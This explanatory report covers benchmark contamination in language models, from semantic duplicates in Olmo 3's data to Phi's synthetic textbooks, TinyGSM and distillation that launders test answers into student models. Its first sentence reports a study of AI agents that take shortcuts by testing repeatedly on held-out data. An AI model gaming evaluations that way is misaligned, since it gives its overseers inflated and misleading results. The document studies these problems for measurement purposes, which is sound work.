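*BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of AI agents that take shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, treats repeated testing on one held-out set as a separate route of contamination because it bypasses the training data. Zhang and colleagues suspect another indirect route in Math-Shepherd, which had one of the largest gaps on GSM1k. A second model scored Math-Shepherd's solution steps during training, and those scores may have conveyed the right steps for GSM8K problems even if the problems were never in the training data.

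Zhang and colleagues also tested several lesser-known models near the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. Many did substantially worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Their developers had a reason to select by GSM8K score because of the leaderboard, but selection may not be the only cause. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues quote the leaderboard's maintainers, who found that some fine-tuning sets included GSM8K.

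### How many look-alike problems does training data contain?

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched for semantic duplicates in the public training data of Olmo 3. They count a training item as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, so the training item may be a more general task. For example, one test problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a differently written function that does the same job.

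They searched a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all the data from later training, about 260 gigabytes of text. A separate model turned each item into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content, and the researchers looked for the training items whose vectors were closest to each test item's. A language model then judged whether the closest matches were duplicates. The search covered four benchmarks, none of them GSM8K or MATH:

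- **MBPP**, a set of short Python problems: every problem had at least one semantic duplicate.
- **CodeForces**, a set of competitive programming problems: 76% had at least one.
- **ZebraLogic**, a set of logic-grid puzzles: the data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set, an error that the Olmo team has since fixed.
- **MuSR**, a set of reasoning problems told as stories: the search found no duplicates.

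The CodeForces figure is less reliable than the MBPP one. In a check against human labels, the first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of pairs that were not duplicates. At that rate, 100 candidates per problem would almost always include at least one false match, so the figure depends on how well a second, stronger judge removed these errors. For MBPP, about 40% of the closest matches were duplicates, far more than such errors could produce. The true number could also be higher, because the first judge missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which the test problem was only part of a larger task, and the search covered only a small part of the pretraining data.

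Developers usually clean their data by removing text that shares long strings with a test question. Spiesberger and colleagues applied several published filters to the duplicates they had found. OpenAI's rule for GPT-4, which flags matching strings of 50 characters, did best and removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. Together, the filters removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates. These percentages are probably lower because the Olmo team had already filtered the data, removing some of the easy matches. Even so, a developer can remove copied test questions and leave nearly all the look-alikes in place.

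Some developers now compare data by meaning too. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes using exact text matching, near-duplicate search and an assessment of meaning to check 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items, including GSM8K, MATH-500 and two years of AIME. That makes about 5 million possible pairs, and the same check on a pretraining set of trillions of words would take far more computation.

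### What happens when a model trains on duplicates of half a benchmark?

To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues split three of the benchmarks in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, with solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5. They tested the model on the original questions from both halves, and on a related benchmark as a control. The table gives accuracy in percent. MuSR and ZebraLogic had several kinds of semantic duplicate, so the table shows only the kind that gave the highest accuracy on MuSR and the simplest rewording of the ZebraLogic puzzles.

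| Benchmark | Training data | Before | Duplicated half | Other half | Control, before | Control, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR | semantic duplicates | 66.0 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 28.3 | 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | semantic duplicates | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1 | 49.3 |
| MBPP | exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3 | 49.2 |
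| MBPP | semantic duplicates | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3 | 67.0 |

Training on semantic duplicates of half the MuSR problems raised accuracy by 22 points on both that half and the other half. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, a gain that extends to new items from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Training on items that were only close in content had little effect on MuSR, so similarity of topic does not explain the gain.

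The other two benchmarks gave different results. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates barely helped, and one heavily altered kind lowered accuracy by more than 8 points on both halves. On MBPP, the duplicates raised accuracy on the other half by 7 points, which is only about one and a half standard errors if the two scores are independent. They also raised accuracy on the control, another programming benchmark, by almost 12 points, so the training may have taught a more general skill.

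The flat control scores are weak evidence that the gains on MuSR and ZebraLogic were narrow. Olmo 3 scores close to chance on the MuSR control, a set of detective puzzles, so a moderate improvement in reasoning might not raise its score. The ZebraLogic control uses science questions, which require a rather different skill.

A second experiment used a more realistic dose. From the MBPP search, the researchers estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training items are semantic duplicates of any given test problem. They fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 ordinary examples, then repeated the training with 500 of those examples replaced by semantic duplicates, four for each of 125 MuSR problems. After ten passes through the data, the models trained on duplicates led the others by this many points:

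| Model | Lead on duplicated half | Lead on other half |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 16.9 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.3 | 11.4 |

The number of look-alikes per problem was natural, but the total was large, since 5% of the examples imitated one benchmark. The per-problem number also comes from MBPP, while MuSR had no natural duplicates. Olmo's lead on the other half appeared only late in training, partly because the model trained on ordinary data got worse. The Qwen results are firmer, with clear leads on both halves after five passes.

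### Can a fresh replica miss the effect?

The half of a benchmark that has no duplicates in the training data is an almost perfect replica of the other half, because both come from the same source and share the same style. In the realistic experiment, the models gained 3 to 6 points more on the duplicated half than on the other. A replica gap would include those 3 to 6 points, about the size of Phi's and Yi's mean gaps on GSM1k, but not the 10 or 11 points that both halves gained.

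In general, if training raises a model's score on the original benchmark by G points, and a share c of that gain carries over to the replica, the training adds

(1 − c) × G

points to the gap. A gap of 4 points could come from a gain of 5 points of which a fifth carries over, or from a gain of 40 points of which nine-tenths does. The gap alone cannot distinguish these cases.

For GSM1k, c is probably high, because its problems closely imitate GSM8K's. Xwin-Math-7B gives a rough estimate. In the final results, it scored 41.1 points higher on GSM8K than Llama-2-7b, the model it was built on, and 37.6 points higher on GSM1k. About 91% of its gain carried over, so the gap widened by only 3.5 points. Those 37.6 points may be a real improvement at mathematics, or partly skill at one style of word problem.

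A family may therefore have a gap near zero, like those of GPT, Claude and Gemini, even if it trained on many benchmark-style problems. This also makes comparisons between families less certain. One family may have a larger gap than another because it trained on more look-alike problems, or because its look-alikes were closer to GSM8K's exact conventions and less useful for GSM1k.

The same may be true of leaks. In the MBPP experiment, exact copies produced a clear 14-point difference between the halves. But in the realistic experiment on MuSR, exact copies helped the two Qwen models on the other half about as much as semantic duplicates did, and a replica would not reveal that part of a leak's effect.

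Spiesberger and colleagues recommend pairing each main benchmark with a control benchmark from the same field, on which the model scores well above chance, and reporting both. For GSM8K, the control would be a test of elementary mathematics in a different style. The two tests would still have to be equally difficult, and a model could score lower on the control because the format is unfamiliar.

### How much of newer models' lead comes from training for the task?

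Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured a broader effect, which they call training on the test task. It covers any use of knowledge about a test during training, such as adding worked questions and answers to pretraining data or choosing data by benchmark score. They do not consider this malpractice, but they worry that developers do it to different degrees, which distorts comparisons between models.

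They tested 56 base models on GSM8K and compared those trained before November 2023 with newer ones. From around that date, developers' reports began to mention practices of this kind. Newer models also tend to use more computation, so the researchers fitted the equation

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c₀) + θN + r

Here C is the computation used in pretraining, estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Accuracy stays at the level of guessing, r, until log C reaches c₀, and then rises at rate α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computation. On GSM8K, θ was 19 points.

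They then fine-tuned every model on the same set of about 600,000 worked maths problems and tested them again, and the newer models' lead disappeared. Older models improved greatly while newer ones improved comparatively little, as one would expect if the newer models had already trained on similar problems. To check the method, the researchers fine-tuned only some copies of the older models, which gave those copies a similar lead over the rest. Training both groups on the problems then removed that lead.

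The adjustment also changed comparisons between families. Before it, Qwen 1.5, whose pretraining data included instructions and answers, looked much better for its compute than Llama 2 or Pythia, which was trained on few such examples. Afterwards, the three families followed nearly the same trend. Models trained on both English and Chinese text also lost their 12-point lead on GSM8K over mainly English ones. Models moved an average of 7.7 places in the ranking of 56, and one moved 21.

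Equal scores after equal training do not prove that the newer models' lead did not reflect real mathematical ability, because the fine-tuning may have taught the older models mathematics that the newer ones had already learned. The lead also may not have disappeared completely. In one version of the analysis, the remaining difference on GSM8K was 0.0 points with a standard error of 3.2, which is compatible with a true difference of 6 points in either direction, more than most gaps on GSM1k.

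On the hardest level of MATH, the same fine-tuning removed only a third of the newer models' lead. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that their practice problems did not resemble MATH closely enough, since its questions and answers contain much more typeset notation. The newer models may also really be better at harder mathematics.

New test questions may not remove the effect, because a model can be good at a form of test without having seen any of its questions. The researchers also used MuSR and GPQA, a science test with restricted access, because their questions were unlikely to have leaked. Newer models led on both, but the lead disappeared after all the models had been trained on multiple-choice questions.

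The study did not include GSM1k, and none of its 56 models was a Phi or Mistral model, so it doesn't show how much training for the task contributed to those two families' gaps. It does show that such training can raise accuracy by more than twice the largest gap on GSM1k.

### Do larger models benefit less from practice on the benchmark?

Meta reports adding the GSM8K and MATH training sets to the last stage of pretraining, called annealing, when the developer gradually reduces the size of each adjustment to the model's parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model improved by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH, which may mean percentage points or relative gains, while the 405-billion-parameter model's improvement was negligible.

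This supports the idea that more capable models gain less from familiarity with a type of problem, because both models had the same practice material from the same developer. On GSM8K, the large model may have had little room to improve, but that explanation is less likely on MATH, which is harder. Meta concludes that its largest model reasons well enough not to need practice on the particular type of problem.

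The pattern resembles Llama 3's gaps on GSM1k, where the 8-billion-parameter base model lost 5.4 points and the 70-billion one lost 1.1. But Meta ran this only as an experiment, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* states that the actual annealing data contained no training sets from commonly used benchmarks. That statement concerns the Llama 3.1 models of July 2024, while the GSM1k results are for models from April. It also doesn't rule out other problems in GSM8K's style, and about a quarter of the pretraining data was mathematics and reasoning.

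### Do the gains survive when two problems are joined?

In *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) built Compositional GSM, a test that keeps GSM8K's mathematics but changes its form. Each of its 1,200 items joins two GSM8K test questions, and the answer to the first becomes a number in the second. In one item, the solver works out that there are six female unicorns in Scotland, then uses six as the volume of Peter's locker to find the volume of Timothy's.

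A model that solves a share S₁ of the first questions and S₂ of the second ones should solve about S₁ × S₂ of the pairs. At 90% on each, that is 81%. The shortfall is the difference between this expected accuracy and the actual one, in percentage points:

| Family | Larger or costlier model | Shortfall | Smaller or cheaper model | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-4o | 1.1 | GPT-4o mini | 14.2 |
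| Gemini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.8 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 11.3 |
| Llama 3 | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 4.9 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 27.5 |
| Gemma 2 | Gemma-2-27B-it | 18.0 | Gemma-2-9B-it | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 72B | 2.6 | 7B | 21.9 |

Phi-3-mini had the largest shortfall. Phi-2's was 12 to 14 points, about the same as that of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, so the result is not evidence against the Phi or Mistral family in particular. Models trained for mathematics also fell short. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solves more than 80% of MATH but fewer than 60% of these pairs of much easier questions. Mathstral and NuminaMath, two other specialised models of that size, had shortfalls of 14.0 and 12.1 points. These shortfalls are large compared with GPT-4o's but smaller than those of general-purpose Llama and Gemma models of similar size, so specialisation may not be the cause.

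Hosseini and colleagues consider leaked questions an unlikely cause, because most models did about as well on the second questions with changed numbers as on the originals. That check can miss a memorised method, which also works with new numbers. In the failures they examined, models often overlooked details in the first question when a second one followed it, and made small errors in the second even after solving the first. Writing Python code instead of prose helped the smaller models much more than the larger ones. It raised accuracy on the pairs by a relative 69% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 2% for the 70-billion one. Much of the shortfall may therefore come from difficulty keeping track of a longer calculation.

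Instruction tuning gives better evidence of training that favours GSM8K's form. The table shows how many points it added to each base model's accuracy:

| Model | Gain on GSM8K | Gain on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 14.1 | 4.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.1 | 12.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22.8 | 4.8 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7.6 | 3.1 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 15.2 | 17.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 8.6 | 19.0 |

If accuracy on single questions rises from 50% to 75%, expected accuracy on pairs rises from 25% to 56%, a larger gain. The three smallest models and Mixtral-8x7B gained much less on the pairs than on single questions. Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3-70B gained more on the pairs, although their developers used similar or identical tuning data for the smaller models in the same families.

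Hosseini and colleagues then fine-tuned the base version of Gemma-2-27B on GSM8K's training problems, once with the original human solutions and once with solutions the model had written itself. For the second set, the model attempted each problem ten times, and the researchers kept the solutions with correct answers. They tested both versions after 50, 100 and 400 training steps.

Accuracy on GSM8K kept rising up to step 400 with both kinds of data, but accuracy on the joined problems rose only until step 100 and then fell. Training on the model's own solutions generally gave better results on both tests than training on human ones. A developer who chose between these checkpoints by GSM8K score would have released the one from step 400, which was worse at the joined problems than the one from step 100, even though no test question had entered the training data. The experiment covers only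 one model and did not include GSM1k, so it is unclear how much of the late gain on GSM8K would have carried over to fresh single problems.

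## Did synthetic textbook-style data cause the Phi gaps?

Synthetic data gave the early Phi models much of their ability on GSM8K and probably contributed to their gaps, but no published experiment shows how much. Microsoft trained similar models with and without synthetic data but reported only their scores on public benchmarks. Phi-4 had a larger share of synthetic data than Phi-3, yet it seems to lose less accuracy on altered problems.

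### How did Microsoft build the Phi training data?

The first Phi model, phi-1, wrote short Python functions. Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, argued that ordinary code files teach a model poorly, because many make no sense on their own or contain little real computation. They wanted training text with the qualities of a good textbook, and assembled it from three sources:

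1. GPT-4 rated the educational value of about 100,000 code files. The team trained a classifier on these ratings and used it to select about 6 billion tokens from a public collection of more than 35 billion.
2. GPT-3.5 wrote just under 1 billion tokens of Python textbooks. The prompts varied the topic and the intended readers, because a model that gets the same request repeatedly tends to produce much the same text.
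3. GPT-3.5 also wrote about 180 million tokens of exercises, each consisting of a description of a function and the code for it.

The team pretrained phi-1 on the filtered code and the textbooks, then fine-tuned it on the exercises. In both the exercises and HumanEval, the programming benchmark, the model reads a description of a function and completes it. Phi-1 solved 29% of HumanEval before fine-tuning and 50.6% after. The textbooks had a smaller effect, raising the score of a 350-million-parameter version from 17.7% to 20.1% when added to the filtered code. The synthetic data that helped most was therefore the part that matched the benchmark's format. Gunasekar and colleagues checked the exercises for overlap with HumanEval, but for commercial reasons they withheld some details of how they generated the data.

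*Textbooks Are All You Need II* (Li, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to everyday language with phi-1.5. They added about 20 billion tokens of new synthetic text to phi-1's 7 billion. To generate it, they started from 20,000 chosen topics and used samples of web text to vary the prompts. The subjects they list include science, daily activities and reasoning about other people's thoughts, but not mathematics. The synthetic textbooks also contained exercises with answers, some of which may have been word problems. Their description of the training data does not mention removing GSM8K's test questions.

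Microsoft introduced Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, in a blog post later in 2023. Phi-3 followed in 2024. According to *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024), most of Phi-3's training was a first phase that used largely filtered web text. The second phase used mainly synthetic text, with a little web text that the developers had filtered more strictly. Phi-1.5, by contrast, had seen almost no web text apart from code.

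For Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, the developers increased the synthetic share again. Synthetic text made up 40% of the training tokens, and web pages rewritten by a language model another 15%. The rest was code (20%, some of it also synthetic), filtered web text (15%) and material such as books and academic papers (10%). The synthetic text came from about 50 kinds of dataset, and training went through it almost 14 times.

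To teach Phi-4 mathematics, Abdin and colleagues used machine-written textbooks and also collected tens of millions of human-written problems and solutions from websites and existing datasets. Many of the problems had no reliable solution, so the team generated several answers with a language model and kept the most common one. They found that human-written questions helped substantially more than synthetic ones.

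They also describe how they removed test questions. Their program compared the training data with 20 benchmarks, including GSM8K and MATH. It flagged any text that shared a run of 13 words with a test question, unless the run was a stock phrase. It then looked at runs of seven words and calculated

overlap = shared runs / number of runs in the shorter text

In one test question, a new man replaces a 53 kg oarsman, which raises the average weight of the ten oarsmen by 1.8 kg, and the solver must find the new man's weight. The program flagged a training problem that had the new man's weight as 71 kg and the number of oarsmen as the unknown, because much of the wording was the same and the overlap was 39%. Abdin and colleagues acknowledge that rephrased questions can get past such filters. They say the process improves on the one for earlier Phi models, so Phi-2 and Phi-3 probably had weaker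 protection.

### How much did synthetic data raise Phi's scores?

Li and colleagues trained two other models with the same architecture as phi-1.5, which allows a comparison between models trained with and without synthetic data. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Training data | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5-web-only | filtered web text and code | below 3 | 17.2 |
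| phi-1.5 | synthetic text and filtered code | 40.2 | 34.1 |
| phi-1.5-web | web text, code and synthetic text | 44.6 | 41.4 |

Adding synthetic data raised the GSM8K score from almost nothing to more than 40%, compared with 14.6% for Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter model. Some of that gain may come from the answer format. Li and colleagues note that the two scores above 40% came from having the model write Python code, but they don't say this about the web-only model's score. A change of format alone is unlikely to account for 40 points, though, because the web-only model's HumanEval score shows that it could write some working code.

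Li and colleagues did not test the models on fresh problems, so we can't tell from their comparison how much the synthetic data added to the gap. If about nine-tenths of the roughly 42-point gain carried over to GSM1k, as it did for Xwin-Math-7B, the data would add about 4 points to the gap, which is close to Phi's mean gap.

Abdin and colleagues made a similar comparison while choosing Phi-4's data. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each and varied the mixture of synthetic text, rewritten web pages and ordinary web text, which together made up 75% of the data. These are the differences from the mixture they finally chose, in points:

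| Mixture | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of all three | −5.8 | −5.4 |
| Weighted towards synthetic text | +2.1 | +4.0 |
| Weighted towards synthetic text and rewritten pages | +1.5 | +1.2 |
| Synthetic text and ordinary web text | −0.7 | −0.7 |

Moving from equal shares to a mixture weighted towards synthetic text raised the GSM8K score by about 8 points and the MATH score by about 9. The team compared mixtures by their scores on public benchmarks, so the selection could also have favoured data that suited GSM8K and MATH. However, the team did not choose the mixture with the best mathematics scores, because more web text helped with factual questions.

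The team also checked whether repeating the synthetic data did any harm. Models trained on 12 passes over this data scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, than models trained on four passes and more web text. Abdin and colleagues saw no overfitting in this result. But MMLU is a public benchmark, so a higher score cannot rule out overfitting.

### Did Microsoft train Phi on TinyGSM?

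Microsoft researchers produced a large set of GSM8K-style problems, but no Phi report is known to list it as training data for a released model. In *TinyGSM*, Liu, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write 12.3 million word problems with Python solutions, about 1.8 billion tokens. They estimate the cost at about $3,600.

Each request gave GPT-3.5 a question from GSM8K's training set, without the solution, and asked for ten similar problems with varied language and several logical steps. About a third of the problems were based on GSM8K questions with irrelevant details added. On average, each of the 7,473 training questions led to about 1,600 new ones. The team discarded very short problems, problems without numbers, and programs that did not run, but it did not check whether the answers were right.

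Fine-tuning on TinyGSM raised a 1.3-billion-parameter phi-1.5 model from 44.6% to 68.2% on GSM8K. A 125-million-parameter model reached 63.1%, and Phi-2 reached 74.3%. The researchers then trained a second model, a verifier, to recognise correct solutions, using attempts at GSM8K's training problems. When the 1.3-billion-parameter model wrote 48 solutions to each test question and a verifier of the same size picked one, accuracy rose to 81.5%. GPT-3.5, which had written the TinyGSM problems, scored 77.4%.

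GPT-3.5 may have been trained on GSM8K's test questions and reproduced some of them, so Liu and colleagues looked for copies. After removing numbers and punctuation, they found that 22 of the 11 million distinct questions shared a run of 13 words with a test question. About 38,000 shared a run of eight words, which can easily happen by chance in stock phrases about money or time. These counts make large-scale copying unlikely but, as the team acknowledges, provide little evidence about paraphrases.

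The team had no matched replica, so it tested the 1.3-billion-parameter model with its verifier on SVAMP, a set of 1,000 word problems made by varying simpler ones. The model solved 75.6%, which shows that it could handle some unfamiliar problems. But SVAMP's problems differ from GSM8K's in difficulty, so this score can't be used to measure a replica gap.

Phi-1.5 had probably not already trained on TinyGSM. Microsoft released it in September 2023, three months before the TinyGSM paper, and a model that had already learned from these problems would probably not have gained another 24 points from them. Phi-2 and Phi-3 came out around the same time as the paper or later, and the TinyGSM team included several Phi developers. Those models could therefore have been trained on the data, but this does not show that they were. The Phi-4 report does not cite TinyGSM.

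It does name another set of word problems, *orca-math-word-problems-200k*, as the source of the oarsmen problem that the filter flagged. Phi-4's developers therefore considered at least one such set for training and probably kept many of its problems. Models outside the Phi family have also been trained on such data. TinyGSM is public, and *Recursive Scaling in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) describes training on 11.7 million of its problems and testing on GSM8K.

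### What was the dispute over phi-1.5?

Suspicion of Phi began well before GSM1k. In September 2023, the AI researcher Susan Zhang posted examples in which phi-1.5 solved maths problems formatted exactly like the benchmark's but failed when the format changed slightly. She took this as a sign of memorisation and called on Microsoft to publish the training data, according to a blog post by Pratyush Maini. He mentions that the developers replied but does not discuss their answers.

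Sensitivity to format could come from training on leaked questions, but a small model that has seen thousands of new problems in one layout may also fail when the layout changes. Changing the numbers while keeping the layout would be a better test for leakage.

Microsoft's public answers to users address narrower questions. In *Evaluating phi-1.5 on GSM8K*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, a user named hacky reported an accuracy of 30.55% with a standard testing program, almost 10 points below the published 40.2%. A Microsoft employee replied with part of the company's scoring code, which loads several common libraries so that fewer programs fail, then runs the Python program that phi-1.5 writes and compares the result with the correct answer. The employee could not share the full test because it depended on internal software.

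The 10-point difference probably reflects how the two tests obtained and marked answers, so it is poor evidence of a leak, but it shows how much phi-1.5's score depended on the setup. A search of the training data could have given better evidence of whether there was a leak. When monology asked for the data in *Plans to release the training dataset?*, monology was told that the developers could not release it at the moment.

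Maini worried less about copied test questions than about how topics were chosen. Li and colleagues had written that good synthetic data requires careful topic selection and a deep understanding of gaps in a model's knowledge. Maini pointed out that developers who choose topics this way may unintentionally teach to the test, though he did not accuse the phi-1.5 team of doing so. He also doubted that phi-1.5 could fairly be compared with ordinary base models. Its developers recommended it for question-and-answer prompts, which suggests that its pretraining data contained a lot of text in that form.

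Maini tested phi-1.5 on other text to see how narrow its training had been. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, was on average 2.1 times that of OPT-1.3B, an older model of the same size. He then had GPT-4 write 120 questions about internet slang. Phi-1.5's answers scored 0.158 for word overlap with the reference answers, compared with 0.228 for Falcon-RW-1B's. These results support the idea that phi-1.5 was strong mainly in the areas its data covered. They don't show whether its developers chose to cover grade-school mathematics with a benchmark in mind.

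The dispute also produced a parody, *Pretraining on the Test Set Is All You Need*, which reports that a tiny model trained on the benchmarks themselves beat phi-1.5. In *From Self-Alignment to LongLoRA*, Raschka read it as a comment on how easily developers can inflate such scores, on purpose or by accident. The parody contains no evidence about Phi's training data.

### What does Phi-4's test on new competition problems show?

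Phi-4's developers ran their own fresh test with the American Mathematics Competitions of November 2024. There were two AMC 10 contests and two harder AMC 12 contests, each with 25 multiple-choice questions. Some questions appear in both an AMC 10 and an AMC 12, which leaves 78 different ones. The questions became available on or after 6 November. By then the team had finished collecting training data and the other companies had released the models in the comparison, so leaked questions cannot explain the scores.

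Each of the 25 questions earns 6 points for a correct answer, 1.5 for a blank and nothing for a wrong answer, so the maximum is 150. All three final candidates for Phi-4 averaged more than 89 points, which takes about 15 correct answers if the model leaves no blanks. Abdin and colleagues found that Phi-4 beat the similar-sized models in the comparison and much larger ones, except for models that write very long chains of reasoning. One of these, QwQ-32B-Preview, scored 124.5, but it had more than twice as many parameters as Phi-4 and wrote about four times as much text.

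The test was almost independent of the choice of model. The team had seen the scores of two candidates when it chose the third, but it had not yet measured the third's score and based its choice on other factors.

The number of questions is a greater limitation. If a model always solves or always fails each question, the standard error of a score near 89 is about 9 points, because 22 of the questions count twice. This gives a 95% margin of about ±17 points. Comparisons between models on the same questions are more reliable.

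Phi-4 also scored 80.4% on MATH, compared with 74.6% for GPT-4o and 66.3% for Llama 3.3 70B. Abdin and colleagues conclude that its performance on the new contests suggests the MATH score is not due to overfitting or contamination. Phi-4 did not fall behind on the AMC, as it should have if leaked MATH questions were the main reason for its lead.

But a good result on a new contest does not rule out an inflated score on an old one. QwQ-32B-Preview did far better than Phi-4 on the new AMC questions, yet it also had the 40-point excess on AIME 2024 in MathArena. Abdin and colleagues report no comparison with an older contest, such as the November 2023 AMC, that could reveal a similar excess for Phi-4.

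The AMC also resembles the competitions that supplied MATH's problems, so practice on competition problems could raise scores on both. AMC scores are weak evidence about the GSM1k gaps, because those gaps involve elementary word problems and earlier Phi models.

Phi-4-reasoning-plus did well on AIME 2025, but this is weaker evidence than earlier contest results. Microsoft published the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) two months after the exam, so the questions could have entered the training data.

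### Do the gaps follow the synthetic data?

The main argument for blaming synthetic data is that both Phi-2 and Phi-3 models lost accuracy on GSM1k, and machine-written training text is the most distinctive thing they share. Such text could also plausibly cause the gap, since exercises in GSM8K's style would help somewhat more on GSM8K than on a close imitation.

But the Phi models also come from the same developer, which may have used the same question collections, applied similar filters or followed the same benchmark scores for each version. Zhang and colleagues could not separate these possible causes because they tested finished models.

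Test questions could even have leaked through the synthetic text. A teacher model that has memorised a benchmark may reproduce its questions in the exercises it writes. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) reports finding such contamination in CodeAlpaca, a programming dataset written by a GPT model, and notes that phi-1's developers had also detected subtle cases. If the Phi gap arose this way, the synthetic data would have caused it, but the data's textbook style would be irrelevant.

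The Phi-3 models' gaps differ, although the models presumably share much of their training data. This is weak evidence against the claim that synthetic textbook-style data caused the gaps, because chance and the choice of prompt could explain the differences. Yi and Xwin-Math had larger mean gaps than Phi, so a family can lose this much accuracy without the Phi recipe, but the recipe may still have contributed to Phi's gaps.

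Phi-4 is a better test because its developers increased the share of synthetic data, yet it lost less than half as much accuracy as Phi-3 on the altered MATH problems in RV-Bench. The amount of synthetic data alone therefore does not predict the gap well. The kind of data may still matter, since Phi-4's synthetic text was more varied and its developers filtered out test questions more carefully. Phi-4 is also a stronger model, so it has less accuracy to gain from familiarity with the original problems.

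### What experiment would settle it?

A direct test would train several copies of one model on the same web text and vary only the added data. One copy could get textbooks on topics unrelated to any benchmark. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes having a model such as Mistral-7B write textbook chapters about keywords drawn at random from web pages. A second copy could get problems modelled on GSM8K's training questions, as in TinyGSM, and a third could get only more web text. The gap should widen in the copy with unrelated textbooks if the textbook style itself causes it, but mainly in the copy with GSM8K-style problems if the cause is imitation of the benchmark.

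The organisation of the textbooks may matter too. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) argues that synthetic textbook data works better when it forms whole books, so the copies would need texts similar in structure as well as length.

The copies would also have to reach a similar accuracy. A model that solves less than 3% of GSM8K, as phi-1.5-web-only did, can't lose more than 3 points on GSM1k, however much its training favored the original questions. The researchers could avoid this limit by starting from a model that already solves about half of GSM8K and had finished training before the GSM1k questions became public. They would need to compare the copies' answers question by question, since the effect in dispute may be only 2 or 3 points.

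## Can distillation carry benchmark style into smaller models?

Distillation can pass on familiarity with a benchmark. Two studies found that a student model gained accuracy on a test, without seeing its questions, because its teacher had been trained for it. Both studies used multiple-choice tests, and most of their students were very small. The maths models with large gaps on GSM1k had more direct exposure. Math-Shepherd, and probably Xwin-Math, trained on material that GPT models generated from GSM8K's training questions. How much distillation adds to a replica gap is still unknown, because published tests seldom compare a student, its teacher and an undistilled model of the same size on fresh problems.

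### What can a student receive from its teacher?

Suppose a developer trains a small model on a strong model's worked solutions. The small model may become better at mathematics in general, which should help as much on fresh problems as on old ones. It may also learn to lay out its solutions as GSM8K does. That should help almost as much on GSM1k as on GSM8K, because GSM1k imitates GSM8K's style.

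Some teacher models rewrite benchmark questions as well as solving them. The student can then learn particular problems and their solution steps, which helps more on the original benchmark than on a fresh replica. If the teacher has trained on the test questions, its outputs may also reveal some of the answers. Accuracy gained this way should mostly disappear on fresh problems, so nearly all of it would add to the replica gap.

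The student can learn from the teacher's text or from its probabilities. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) calls these black-box and white-box distillation. Black-box distillation needs only text, so it works even with a closed model. White-box distillation needs access to the teacher's internal values or to its logits, the raw scores from which it calculates the probability of each next token.

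Probabilities contain more information. Suppose a teacher has worked out that Janet has nine eggs to sell at $2 each. It might give "18" a probability of 90% as the next number and "11" a probability of 6%. A student that trains on text sees one number, usually 18. A student that trains on probabilities also learns how likely the teacher finds 11 and every other continuation. It often does so by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

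Σ p_T(x) × log( p_T(x) / p_S(x) )

where p_T(x) and p_S(x) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token x. The sum is zero when the two models agree on every token.

### Can a student learn the answers to a test it never sees?

Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024), in *Data Laundering*, deliberately trained teachers on test questions. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with four options each, and MMLU-Redux, a rechecked version of the general-knowledge test MMLU. They then distilled each teacher into a student using a legitimate dataset, either MedMCQA (medical exam questions) or RACE (reading-comprehension questions). The student saw only the questions in that dataset, their correct answers and the teacher's scores for the options. Its training minimised

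(1 − α) × L_hard + α × L_soft

L_hard measures how far the student's scores are from the correct answers, and L_soft measures how far they are from the teacher's scores. When α is 1, training uses only the teacher's scores.

The main student was a two-layer version of BERT, an early language model that is far too small to reason about advanced science. After ordinary training on MedMCQA or RACE, it solved 25.8% of GPQA, about what guessing would give. After distillation through MedMCQA, it solved 73.9%, close to the 77.3% of OpenAI's o1. These are the results for students that trained on MedMCQA:

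| Student | Teacher | GPQA | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 2 layers | BERT, 2 layers | 73.9 | 62.3 |
| BERT, 2 layers | BERT, 12 layers | 59.4 | 47.0 |
| GPT-2, 2 layers | GPT-2, 2 layers | 43.0 | 33.2 |
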